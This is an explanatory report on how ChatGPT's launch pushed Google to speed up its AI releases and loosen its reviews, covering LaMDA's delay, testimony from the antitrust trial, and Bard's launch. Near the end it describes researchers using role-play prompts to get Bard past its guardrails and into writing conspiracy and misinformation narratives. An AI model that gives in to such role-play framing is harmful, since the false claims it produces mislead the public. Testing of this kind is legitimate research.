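# How the threat to search changed Google's AI release speed and risk tolerance, 2023–2025

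## Google Search, its product reviews and the arrival of ChatGPT

Google runs the world's most widely used search engine and accounts for most of the business of its parent company, Alphabet. Its researchers also did much of the early work behind generative AI, software that writes text or makes images. Until 2023, though, the company released very little of this technology for the public to use directly. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a much smaller company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary sentences. Over the next three years Google released its own chatbot, an image generator, AI-written summaries above its search results and a conversational version of search. Some employees feared that competition was rushing product development. Google's leaders replied that the company could move faster and remain responsible.

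### How search earns money

A search on Google costs the user nothing. Advertisers pay for links that appear with the results, and they generally pay when somebody clicks. Alphabet follows this business through two numbers in its annual filing for 2022: paid clicks, which are users' clicks on advertisements, and cost-per-click, which is click-driven revenue divided by the number of paid clicks. Put the other way round:

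click revenue = paid clicks × cost-per-click

The filing's "Google Search & other" revenue, which includes advertising on Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store, was $162.5 billion in 2022, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue. Accounts of the period often give the 2021 total of $149 billion instead, as Grant (2023) does in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Google spends part of this revenue on payments to browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile carriers for sending it searches.

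A chatbot could hurt this business in two ways. People might take their questions to ChatGPT, and Google would lose the searches and any ad clicks. Or Google might add a chatbot to its own search page and keep its users but still lose ad clicks, because people who already have an answer have less reason to follow a link. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who now runs a company building similar technology, described this second problem to Grant and Metz of The New York Times in December 2022, saying that nobody would click on ads if Google answered every query perfectly.

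An example with invented numbers shows why the second route worried people. Suppose 1,000 searches produce 50 paid clicks at $1 each, which is $50. If a rival takes 100 of them, Google earns $45. If Google keeps all 1,000 searches but its own direct answers cut paid clicks by a fifth, it earns $40. Google would then lose more revenue to its own answers than to the rival, at least until it finds a way to put advertisements into the answers.

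Grant and Metz gave two reasons why Google might hesitate to replace search with a chatbot. The first was that chatbots mix fact with fiction and can produce biased or hateful text, which could turn people against the company. The second was that they were poorly suited to advertising. A company worried only about advertising would have released just as little, so Google's slowness before 2022 is weak evidence that it was being careful.

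*OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022) appeared within a week of the launch, by which time ChatGPT had more than a million users. But not everyone thought the danger to search was large. Brian Nowak, who followed Alphabet for Morgan Stanley, remained confident in the company. In a note that CNBC described in an article reposted by Newsio, he conceded that language models could take market share and displace Google as people's way into the internet, but argued that habits are hard to change and that Google was building similar models. Industry estimates still gave Google at least 90% of the search market. Google had other worries, though, as search revenue had recently grown by only 4% on a year earlier and a senior executive had said in July that TikTok and Instagram were drawing younger users away. Google's leaders were responding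 in December 2022 to the prospect of losing search users to chatbots, and only later evidence could show whether that happened.

### Who could stop or delay a product

Google's system for reviewing AI dates from 2018, when employees protested against a Pentagon contract that used the company's software to analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles, including commitments to avoid unfair bias, test for safety and stay out of weapons, and appointed reviewers to apply them. That December, it described three levels of review. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, privacy advisers and lawyers, made the first assessment and handled daily work. Senior experts from across Alphabet gave technical advice. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases, including any that affected several products. This council appears to be what later accounts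 call the Advanced Technology Review Council.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes how the company reviewed AI projects. A review began when a team asked for advice or when reviewers picked out a project from new research papers and product ideas. The reviewers identified the relevant principles, weighed the scale of possible benefits and harms, and looked for precedents in earlier decisions. They could ask for technical tests, such as a check for bias, and propose changes. They then decided whether Google should pursue the application, but if it involved several products, executives made the decision. Under that rule, a language model intended for search, Gmail and YouTube would go to the executives.

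Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defines risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching a product, for instance where a medical tool might help patients who would otherwise go without. They could approve a product, approve it with recommendations or ask for more thorough changes. They let most projects go ahead once the teams had applied their suggestions. The central team carried out hundreds of reviews in 2022, some at the request of the teams behind Search, Ads and YouTube. LaMDA, the chatbot Google had built but not released, went through eleven reviews.

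Google's reviewers could block a product's release. In 2022 Google kept Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text, from the public after its assessments found social stereotypes in the output, including a general tendency to show people with lighter skin. Staff could not generate pictures of people even in early internal tests. They complained, partly because rival models allowed it, and researchers relaxed the rule only after testing a filter for photorealistic faces on 20,000 synthetic images. Dave (2024), in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, reported that the responsible innovation team had stopped the release of image generators and of voice-synthesis software that could have been used to make deepfakes.

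However, Dave found that review against the AI principles was voluntary for most teams, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review. The lawyers Google mentioned in 2018 belonged to the responsible innovation team, so they took part in an ethics review only if one was held. A product could therefore pass its privacy review and reach the public without the central team examining its tendency to invent facts. Large projects could also go unreviewed. Business Insider reported that Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, was not among the first hundred or so projects reviewed under the 2018 system.

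The team was also small, at about 30 people. In 2022 Google moved it into its compliance office, saying this would centralise oversight. Some members feared the move would shift their work from protecting the public to protecting Google. In January 2024 the team's founder, Jen Gennai, stopped leading it, and Google transferred 90% of the staff to its trust and safety division, which fights abuse of its services. A spokesperson told Dave that this would strengthen the work, but employees who spoke anonymously said it had added to their worries about haste. By then a council inside Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had already taken over ethical review of Google's most advanced models.

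### From ChatGPT's launch to a plan for 20 products

Google's leaders gave their first recorded response at an all-hands meeting in the week after Carpenter's article. According to the CNBC account on Newsio, one of the employees' top-voted questions was whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA "for a while". Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, answered that the company had similar capabilities but far more "reputational risk" than a start-up, so it had to move more conservatively. He meant that people trust what Google tells them, and false answers would damage that trust. He said that models make things up, and gave the example of a claim that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal.

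The meeting is a useful baseline because Dean told the staff that the technology was not yet ready for a broad rollout. But in the same answer he said Google was "absolutely looking" to put language models into more prominent products. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said the company had much planned for 2023 and had to be "bold and responsible".

That December, Gennai suggested to the responsible innovation team that faster releases might require some compromises, according to Bloomberg's report in Insurance Journal, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google scores products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for release. Gennai said child safety would still need 100%, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, 80% or 85% might be enough, where staff might otherwise have insisted on 99%. Few statements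 from the period come so close to a direct admission that standards could be lowered. But this was advice given in a meeting, and it does not show what score any product received.

On 21 December Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Until the company's conference in May, staff from research, trust and safety and other departments would help to develop and release new AI products. Including trust and safety staff could have brought people who think about abuse into product teams earlier, or taken them away from checking what those teams made.

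Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, also rejoined the discussion that month. Grant's article of 20 January 2023 described several meetings, held at Pichai's invitation, in which the two reviewed the company's AI strategy and approved plans to put more chatbot features into search. According to a slide presentation and two anonymous sources, Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products during the year and demonstrate a version of search with chatbot features. The Decoder, citing a Bloomberg report, later described the order as broader, requiring Google to add generative AI within months to every major service with over a billion users.

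Grant wrote that Pichai had declared the code red. Pichai denied it in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (Newton and Roose, 2023), a podcast episode from the end of March: "I did not issue a code red." But he immediately conceded that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and agreed that teams had been told to "move with urgency". He also confirmed calling the founders. The label and who used it first remain in dispute. Newton believed that promotions and bonuses for many employees now depended on reaching some goal related to AI. If so, the emergency changed what individual employees had to gain from a launch.

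Roose also asked whether safety or the state of the product had kept Google from releasing a chatbot in 2022. "It's tough to say," Pichai replied, and said that many things have to come together for a product to succeed. Dean had made a stronger claim in December that Google was being cautious.

### Measuring speed and caution

*Release speed* is the number of days from a rival's launch to Google's, or from a limited test to general availability. *Risk tolerance* is the extent to which Google accepts known or untested faults at launch. People outside the company can't observe risk tolerance directly, so they have to judge it from reviews, thresholds, limits on use and published documents, each of which can mislead.

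| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days to launch | Days from a rival's launch, or from a limited test, to Google's release | Years of work may come before the first day counted |
| Length of review | How long reviewers have a product before launch | Time in a queue looks the same as time spent testing |
| Readiness thresholds | The score a product needs in a category such as fairness | A score is only as good as the test behind it |
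| Limits on audience and topic | Who may use a product, and which requests it declines | A limit may reflect the law or a shortage of computing power |
| Gap between release and safety documentation | Days from public access to a model card, a short document on a model's uses, limits and safety tests | Staff may finish the tests well before they publish the results |

A faster launch can be as careful as a slow one. Google already had LaMDA when ChatGPT appeared, so a chatbot released a few months later would draw on more than a few months' work. Reviews can also get faster without becoming less thorough. If a product waits six weeks for a two-week review, hiring more reviewers could cut the total from eight weeks to two without reducing scrutiny. Pichai made roughly this argument when Newton asked about a fast-track review for AI products, saying that large companies develop bottlenecks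 and that removing them is a matter of efficiency. A company can also release a more limited product early. Pichai said that Google had deliberately given Bard, its first public chatbot, one of its smaller models.

The same review standard could also lead to a different decision once a rival had moved. Google's reviewers were supposed to consider the harm of not launching, and that harm arguably grew when millions of people could get a chatbot elsewhere. Pichai told Newton and Roose that Google had perhaps looked more at where such models go wrong, while users saw their potential. A company that learns its customers are more forgiving of errors than it had feared may release sooner because it expects less damage to its reputation, even if it is no more willing to take risks. The public would still encounter the same errors. Showing greater risk tolerance requires more specific evidence, such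 as a lower passing score, a warning that someone overruled, or a fault that once held a product back and later did not.

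## LaMDA, the chatbot Google held back until 2023

### What LaMDA could do and who could use it

LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, was a family of models for open-ended conversation that Google announced in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared. It grew out of Meena, which Google in 2020 had called the most advanced chatbot ever, according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022). LaMDA could draw on the whole conversation when it replied, not only the user's last message. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

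LaMDA's engineers knew about its main faults well before a rival put pressure on Google to release it. *LaMDA* (2022), published that January, reported that making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did less for its safety and accuracy. To make it safer, the engineers had it draft several replies, then used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to filter out harmful or biased ones. To make it more accurate, they let it consult outside tools, including a search system and a calculator, so that it could base its answers on known sources instead of on what sounded plausible. They reported progress on both problems and called the filtering method promising, but did not claim to have solved either problem.

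Google had opened LaMDA only to its own staff until August 2022, according to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*. That month it began admitting outsiders from a waitlist through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Small groups of Android users in the United States got access first, and iPhone users were to follow within weeks, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. When Google (2022) extended the scheme to New Zealand that October, it told users that they were not testing finished products.

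AI Test Kitchen offered three demonstrations, none of which could replace a search engine. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to explore it. In "List It", the user gave a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" allowed a free conversation, but only about dogs. ZDNet noted that Meta had put fewer limits on how the public could talk to its own chatbot.

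Google also invited the novelist Robin Sloan and several other authors to try Wordcraft, a writing tool derived from LaMDA. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the tool wrote poorly, producing clichés and showing some gender bias. But some authors found it useful for research, like a faster and more decisive Google search, and asked it about Venice in 1700 or for the verb for what fireflies do. A few testers were already using LaMDA for the kind of question they would normally have typed into Google Search.

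### The developers who wanted a release

Some of the people who built the chatbot thought Google was being too cautious. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had created a chatbot more than two years earlier that they believed could change how people searched the internet. Shazeer had also co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind LaMDA and ChatGPT. The two left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Shazeer later said in an interview that large companies see too much brand risk to launch anything fun. Google licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024 and rehired both men.

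Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* summarises the Journal's finding that executives feared for both Google's search advertising and its reputation. They also worried that a chatbot that condensed many websites into one paragraph would send those sites fewer visitors and could worsen Google's long-running disputes with news organisations. The Journal's account therefore supports both explanations that Google and the US government would put to a judge later that year.

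### What Google and the government told the court

In *United States v. Google*, the Justice Department accused Google of protecting a monopoly in search through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, for which it paid $26 billion in 2021. Google's delay in releasing chatbots was relevant because the department had to show harm to consumers. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) explained that evidence of deliberately slowed technology would help to show this, and that similar arguments had worked in the case that broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s.

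Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president in charge of search, explained Google's delay on 26 October 2023 under questioning by the company's own lawyer. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), he said that Google had used transformers inside its search engine since 2018 to work out what people meant. In a search for "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets", for example, the software has to recognise which of the nouns is the thing the person wants to buy. ChatGPT let users interact with the same technology directly, which Google had tested but not released. "Our sense was it was not quite yet responsible," he said, because of "factuality and toxicity". He meant that the models gave wrong answers more often than Google would tolerate and could "go on a rant". He did not mention LaMDA.

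The department's lawyers drew the opposite conclusion from the same delay, arguing that Google had long had the people and technology to offer AI-written answers but had held them back for fear of losing its monopoly. Google stopped hesitating and declared a "code red" only after Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for its Bing search engine became public. The lawyers said the speed of that response showed Google could have moved earlier.

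In its *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), filed after the evidence closed in its monopoly case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that competition makes Google move faster. In the part that HackerNoon reposted as *Google's Contracts Reduce Investment And Innovation Among Market Participants*, the department relied on its economic expert, Michael Whinston, who had testified that "Google is going to run faster if it has more competition." It cited an earlier example from Europe, where Google had to let people setting up new phones choose their search engine after a 2018 European Commission ruling. Google responded by spending millions of dollars and assigning more engineers to new search features in certain European countries. The department presented Bard, the LaMDA-based chatbot that Google announced a day before Microsoft's event in February 2023, as a later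 example of Google responding to competition. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president for search, denied at the trial that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a monopolist might gain by waiting. Let N be the profit a chatbot would bring in, S the search profit it would displace, and H the cost to Google of the chatbot's mistakes, including lost trust. With no serious rival, a launch pays only if:

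N > S + H

Suppose launching a chatbot would gain Google 10, but Google would lose 8 from search and another 5 from the harm caused by the chatbot's mistakes. Launching would leave Google 3 worse off, so it waits. Then a rival launches a chatbot that will take the 8 from search whatever Google does. That loss no longer counts against launching, so Google would now be 5 better off if it launched, even though its chatbot makes as many mistakes as before.

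In a separate part of its filing, the department also argued that generative AI was not a reasonable substitute for a search engine. It needed this argument to keep the market narrow enough for Google to count as a monopolist, but the argument makes Google's supposed fear of chatbots harder to explain. Both claims can be true if Google feared what chatbots might become. Google's executives played down AI in court while Pichai was telling investors how excited the company was about it. Alba and Nylen judged that Raghavan's testimony contradicted Google's public statements in almost every other setting.

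### Which explanation fits better

Google's sudden speed, the department's best-known point, shows that Google had the technology, which Google never denied. It doesn't show that search profits caused the delay, because fear of harm from mistakes would also predict a long wait followed by a rush. In the model above, search profits play no part when S is 0. If H is 12, Google still waits because mistakes would harm it too much. If millions of people then get used to a rival's mistakes and H falls to 8, Google launches.

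Statements from before ChatGPT are more useful, because nobody at Google yet had to explain why it had come second. About four weeks before ChatGPT launched, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research, told the Associated Press that Google did not want people to produce AI text and images "en masse without any controls", and that he did not think it would be responsible for Google to drive that. The antitrust suit was already two years old, so he had some reason to choose his words carefully. But his answer agrees with a technical paper from that January, in which LaMDA's engineers described faults they were trying to fix. The concern about accuracy and safety was real, and Google did not invent it for the trial.

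It is harder to show that this concern kept LaMDA from the public. If Google had been waiting for its models to become accurate enough, it would have released one only once they were. Yet in October 2023, seven months after Bard opened to the public, Raghavan told the court that Google was "still not completely certain in our responsibility in doing this". He pointed to warnings, a limited number of countries and, for the new AI-written summaries in search, a requirement that users opt in. Google could have used all of these in 2022, and could have offered LaMDA to adults who accepted a warning, on many more subjects than dogs. By Raghavan's account, the models still had faults, but Google had changed its view of which faults it could responsibly release. Competition brought about this change, which might have been reasonable once people could get a chatbot elsewhere.

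Google's releases give some support to its claim that it was worried about errors. Raghavan testified that about 80% of searches show no ads, so a company worried only about losing ad clicks could have tried AI-written answers on those searches before 2023 with little direct loss of revenue. By the time of the trial, Google was testing such answers on shopping searches, where advertisers spend money, but holding them back on legal and medical questions, where a mistake could do serious harm. Neither fact settles what Google's motive was in 2021, however. People who get used to asking a chatbot about history may soon ask it about shoes too, so experimenting on ad-free searches still put some ad revenue at risk. And the shopping answers came after Microsoft had moved, when holding back would no longer have protected much.

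Google had also published the transformer design in 2017 for anyone to use, which Raghavan said was the company's tradition with "breakthrough science". It seems more likely that Google shared its research freely and saw little reason to hurry to release products than that it had a settled plan to suppress the technology. With such a plan, it would hardly have given the design to its competitors, although few people in 2017 could have known what it would lead to.

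The department had written evidence that Google once put revenue ahead of a better product. In 2018, Google engineers considered making it easier for people who typed the name of a website, such as Facebook, to skip the results page and go straight to the site. The product team expected users to benefit. A senior director blocked the change, and the department quoted her message about the people Google would lose from its results pages. For Bard, the same filing cited no comparable message and relied on the order of events. The most direct evidence of that motive is still the Journal's second-hand report that executives feared for search advertising.

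Google's fear of errors is hard to separate from its interest in protecting its search monopoly. Raghavan explained that Google's advertising system estimates how much a set of ads will annoy or disappoint users and subtracts that from the expected revenue, because users who have a bad experience go away. By the same logic, a chatbot that invents facts is a commercial problem as well as an ethical one. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". He also thought chatbots cost too much to run to seriously threaten Google's search business, which would have given Google another reason to wait. The evidence that Google feared errors is stronger than the evidence that it set out to protect its monopoly. But the monopoly meant Google had little to lose by waiting, and it might well have accepted more errors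 sooner if delay had been riskier.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He based the ruling on Google's default contracts, so he did not need to decide why the company had kept a chatbot private. He agreed with the department that the contracts had reduced the incentive to invest and innovate in search, which makes its account of the delay more plausible. He also doubted that AI would change the search market quickly. In his 2025 opinion on remedies, he noted that no witness at the first trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, MLex reported.

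### How Google's leaders later explained the delay

Dean, Pichai and Brin all spoke again in 2025 about Google's decision to hold back LaMDA. By then Google had a successful chatbot, which made it easier to admit that the company had been slow.

Dean gave the most detailed account, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that February. He recalled that staff had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, but Google judged the models as it would a search engine, which ought to be right every time. The models fell far short of that standard and sometimes produced offensive text. Dean said Google had not appreciated how useful they could be for tasks that nobody would use a search engine for. His account suggests that Google held LaMDA to the wrong standard, and that people wanted help with writing or ideas even from a system that got facts wrong.

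Pichai was less self-critical. At a Salesforce conference in October, he credited OpenAI with going first and said Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later anyway. He said the version Google had in 2022 still had too many problems for people to have accepted it from the company. No published plan from before ChatGPT confirms that timing, and the dogs-only demonstration, which was still running in autumn 2022, does not suggest that Google was close to a general release.

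Brin went furthest, saying at Stanford University in December that Google had "messed up". He said it had not taken the transformer seriously enough after 2017, had spent too little on computing power to build larger models, and had been too scared to show chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. That fear fits what Dean had told staff in December 2022 about reputational risk. Safety concerns might also justify keeping a model private, but they do not explain why a company would neglect to build a better one. Brin did not mention competition or search revenue, but his account of underinvestment is very close to Whinston's description in court of a company that spends too little on a promising technology while its main business is secure.

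## Bard, 2023: a chatbot built in 100 days

### From a December deadline to a public announcement

In December 2022 Google gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice-president, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, WIRED reported in 2025. About 100 employees moved to her project from other teams. Google opened the chatbot, called Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, about 100 days after mid-December. The team built Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA, an existing model that Google had thought too unreliable for general release.

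Google announced Bard on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) offered the chatbot first to "trusted testers" outside the company and promised a wider release within weeks. In *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, Bove (2023) linked the announcement to the code red and noted that Pichai had told investors the week before to expect a release "very soon".

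The announcement included an example in which Bard explained the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. Bard credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers using a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Alphabet then lost about $100 billion in market value. *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) attributed the loss to the error. Investors were probably also reacting to Microsoft. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) reported that they seemed to have hoped for more from Google now that it had a serious competitor.

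Jeff Dean had warned staff about this kind of damage two months earlier, and the company could now put a dollar figure on it. Google released Bard anyway. Alphabet's shares rose almost 4% the day Bard opened, so investors did not seem to want Google to wait for a more accurate chatbot.

Employees called the February announcement "rushed" and "botched", and some complained to Pichai at a company-wide meeting on 2 March. CNBC obtained a recording, and Elias's report on it later became an exhibit in the antitrust trial. Pichai said news of Bard might have leaked once outside testers had it, so Google wanted to explain it first. That explains why Google published the blog post, but not why it began outside testing the day before Microsoft's event. Another employee wrote that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, saying Google had worked on AI for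 a long time and spent more on AI research than any other company.

### What employees found when they tested Bard

In February Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard and to replace any bad answers with better ones, according to CMSWire. He also told them that being first does not always mean being the best. By 21 March, 80,000 employees had helped, he wrote in a launch-day memo that CNBC obtained and Newsio (2023) reposted. If each gave the time he requested, they spent 160,000 to 320,000 hours in total. Google had also invited 10,000 trusted testers.

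Bard had many testers for a product with a 100-day deadline, but their number does not show how good it had to be before Google would release it. Some of them reported alarming answers. A Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal quoted an employee who called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, someone posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

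These were individual complaints, and Bloomberg did not report how often Bard made such mistakes or whether Google had fixed the worst of them by 21 March. But Google clearly knew before the launch that Bard could give false and dangerous answers. In his memo, Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong" and said user feedback was critical to improving the product. The launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), included an example of Bard giving the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant when asked for easy indoor plants.

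At the 2 March meeting, an employee asked why Google wanted to put a technology that was bad at facts into search, which exists to find true information. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion, but added that Google could not stop people from using it like search. Elizabeth Reid also told staff that Bard was separate from search. Some employees told CNBC that this looked like a change of plan, because executives had been saying in the weeks before the announcement that the technology could go into search.

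The distinction mattered for how accurate Bard had to be, since Google had judged its earlier chatbots by the standard of a search engine. A lower standard is defensible when somebody wants help with a poem, but a person who asks how to land a plane needs the stricter one, and Google was offering the same chatbot to both.

### A faster route through review

Google's leaders began pressing for faster reviews soon after ChatGPT appeared. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a repost of an April 2023 New York Times investigation. Jen Gennai, who attended the meeting as head of the responsible innovation team, described it to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. She said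 Walker presented the releases as the company's priority, asked for the executives' concerns and told them, "Let's get in line." He wanted AI projects reviewed faster, and some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai's advice to her own team that December pointed the same way: 80% or 85% on fairness might do instead of 99%, though child safety would stay at 100%. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores. If a score is the share of test questions that a product handles acceptably, the change would be large:

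failures at 99% = 1 in 100

failures at 80% = 20 in 100

On that reading, Google would accept up to 20 times as many biased answers. But a score could also combine several tests or measure how much of a checklist a team had completed, in which case the practical difference might be much smaller. Bard's fairness score never became public. Still, Gennai presented the lower figure as a way to release products sooner, and she did not suggest that 99% had been the wrong target. Her advice is therefore evidence that at least the person who supervised the reviewers had become more willing to accept a known type of fault.

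In January 2023 Grant reported on a slide presentation that set out a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly. Google would also look for ways to let the teams building AI review their own work, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". The word is hard to read any other way in a plan for releasing products faster, although Altman's remark was partly self-promotion. He was running Google's main competitor, and he added that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

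Letting product teams review their own work is riskier than a fast track alone, which might only have cut waiting time. The teams know the product best and can fix problems early, but they also have a deadline to meet, and after the code red many of them reportedly had bonuses and promotions at stake. The Statesman's *Google may introduce ChatGPT competitor in May* reported that the slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks, all of which could bring Google lawsuits or trouble with regulators. False medical or safety advice, which worried the employees testing Bard, was not listed as a main risk.

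The slides described a plan, and no published record shows how Google applied the Green Lane to Bard. Bloomberg's sources said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of, or try to kill, the generative AI tools in development.

### The dispute over the risk evaluation

Before it evaluated Bard, Gennai's team had already warned that chatbots could give people false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable large-scale online harassment. In March, two members of the team recommended blocking Bard's release in a risk evaluation. They believed it was not ready despite its safeguards, two people familiar with the process told The New York Times. Employees and the company disagree about what happened next.

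| Question | What employees told reporters | What Gennai or Google replied |
|---|---|---|
| What did Gennai do to the evaluation? | She removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to Communications Today | She corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks |
| Could the reviewers advise against a launch? | They did so in writing | Bard was an experiment, so they were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead |
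| Who made the decision? | Gennai overruled her team, according to Insurance Journal | Senior leaders in product, research and business decided after she sent them the analysis |
| Did anyone with authority object? | Reporters named no senior objector | Google told WIRED that no team with a role in approving launches advised against this one |

These accounts are largely compatible. Gennai could have overruled her reviewers' recommendation and then left the launch decision to more senior people. She could also have added risks to the list while describing the existing ones as less severe. Nobody disputes that the evaluation changed before the senior leaders saw it, and Gennai has not denied removing the recommendation. Her explanation, that the reviewers were not supposed to make one, suggests that she did.

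The accounts differ on whether Gennai made the evaluation more accurate or less alarming. Only the two versions of the document could settle this, and neither newspaper published them. The claim that she played down the risks comes from two anonymous people, although Bloomberg, which interviewed 18 current and former employees for a separate report, also reported that she overruled the evaluation. Gennai answered under her own name, but she was defending her own conduct.

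Whether Google's statement to WIRED is true depends on who counts as having a role in approving launches. If the responsible innovation team could only list risks, the statement is true even though two of its members wanted to stop Bard. But under Google's published process, reviewers also helped decide whether a project went ahead, and the same team had stopped the release of image generators. According to Gennai, the team's members were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to launch Bard.

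It is also unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release. Gennai said she had sent the leaders "the resulting analysis", meaning the version she had edited, but they may have heard about the recommendation some other way. According to Gennai, they decided that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told The New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, so the reviewers' concerns may have affected how Bard was released.

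Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had carried out sufficient safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others believed that new technology should reach the public as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Engineers had complained that it was hard to get access to the company's best models, and some tried out ideas on other companies' models first. In their view, the old system had caused delays without improving safety.

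Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* reports that the company reviewed all generative AI projects against its principles and more than doubled its reviews, to over 500. In April, two employees had told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were still almost entirely voluntary, except for certain sensitive subjects, research papers and Google Cloud's products. Google may have tightened the rule for generative AI during the year. But the increase does not show that reviews became more thorough, and Google had far more AI products to review in 2023. The January layoffs had also removed at least three people from the staff working on responsible AI, including the head of governance and programmes.

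### What the "experiment" label limited

Google's leaders decided during the code red that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment, employees told Bloomberg. The label also weakened an internal check. Gennai gave it as the reason her reviewers could not advise against a launch.

The limits that came with the label were more substantial. On 21 March, only people in the United States and the United Kingdom could join the waitlist, and Google would not say how many it would admit, according to Fortune (2023). Google warned users in a notice that Bard would not always be right. It capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep it on topic, often showed several drafts of an answer, and added a "Google it" button so users could check the answer with a search. It also tested for replies that might lead people to mistake Bard for a human and limited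 Bard's claims to be one, which partly addressed the reviewers' worry about emotional attachment.

Google's definition of risk accounts for how often a harm occurs, so the number of users matters. In a hypothetical example, if one answer in 100 contains a harmful mistake and 10,000 people each ask ten questions a day, Bard gives 1,000 harmful answers a day. With a million users, it gives 100,000. A waitlist keeps the total down by limiting the number of users. A disclaimer or a search button may reduce the harm if it persuades people to check answers, but each answer still has a one in 100 chance of being harmful.

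Bard had far looser limits on subject matter than AI Test Kitchen, where open-ended conversation was restricted to dogs. Six months later, people admitted from the waitlist could ask Bard about medicine, law or flying a plane. Google wanted Bard to avoid taking sides on polarising subjects, but it now mostly limited how many people could use the chatbot rather than what they could discuss.

In the February announcement, Pichai said the smaller model needed much less computing power, so Google could offer Bard to more people and collect more feedback. The smaller model was not clearly a safety measure. Judging by the LaMDA engineers' results on model size, it may have made Bard somewhat less fluent without making it much safer or much more dangerous.

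Outside researchers soon got around the guardrails. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, asked Bard to write about 100 false or hateful narratives, often by telling it to play a part. Prakash reported that Bard complied in 96 cases, and in 78 of those it gave no sign that the claim was disputed. When the researchers asked for a fantasy story about a fake illness called "C0v1d", Bard wrote that the government had invented the illness, and presented this as a fact hidden from the public. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, got misinformation from Bard on 76 of 100 prompts.

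Both groups' tests show that Bard was easy to misuse, which was one of the dangers Gennai's team had listed. They do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter a falsehood, because both groups were trying to make Bard fail, and someone who asks for a story containing a conspiracy theory knows what they have asked for. NewsGuard had also found very high rates of misinformation from OpenAI's GPT-4, so Google may have been no more careless than its main rival. A Google spokesperson told Prakash that the company would act against hateful or dangerous content, and that it expected users to test Bard's limits, which would help improve it.

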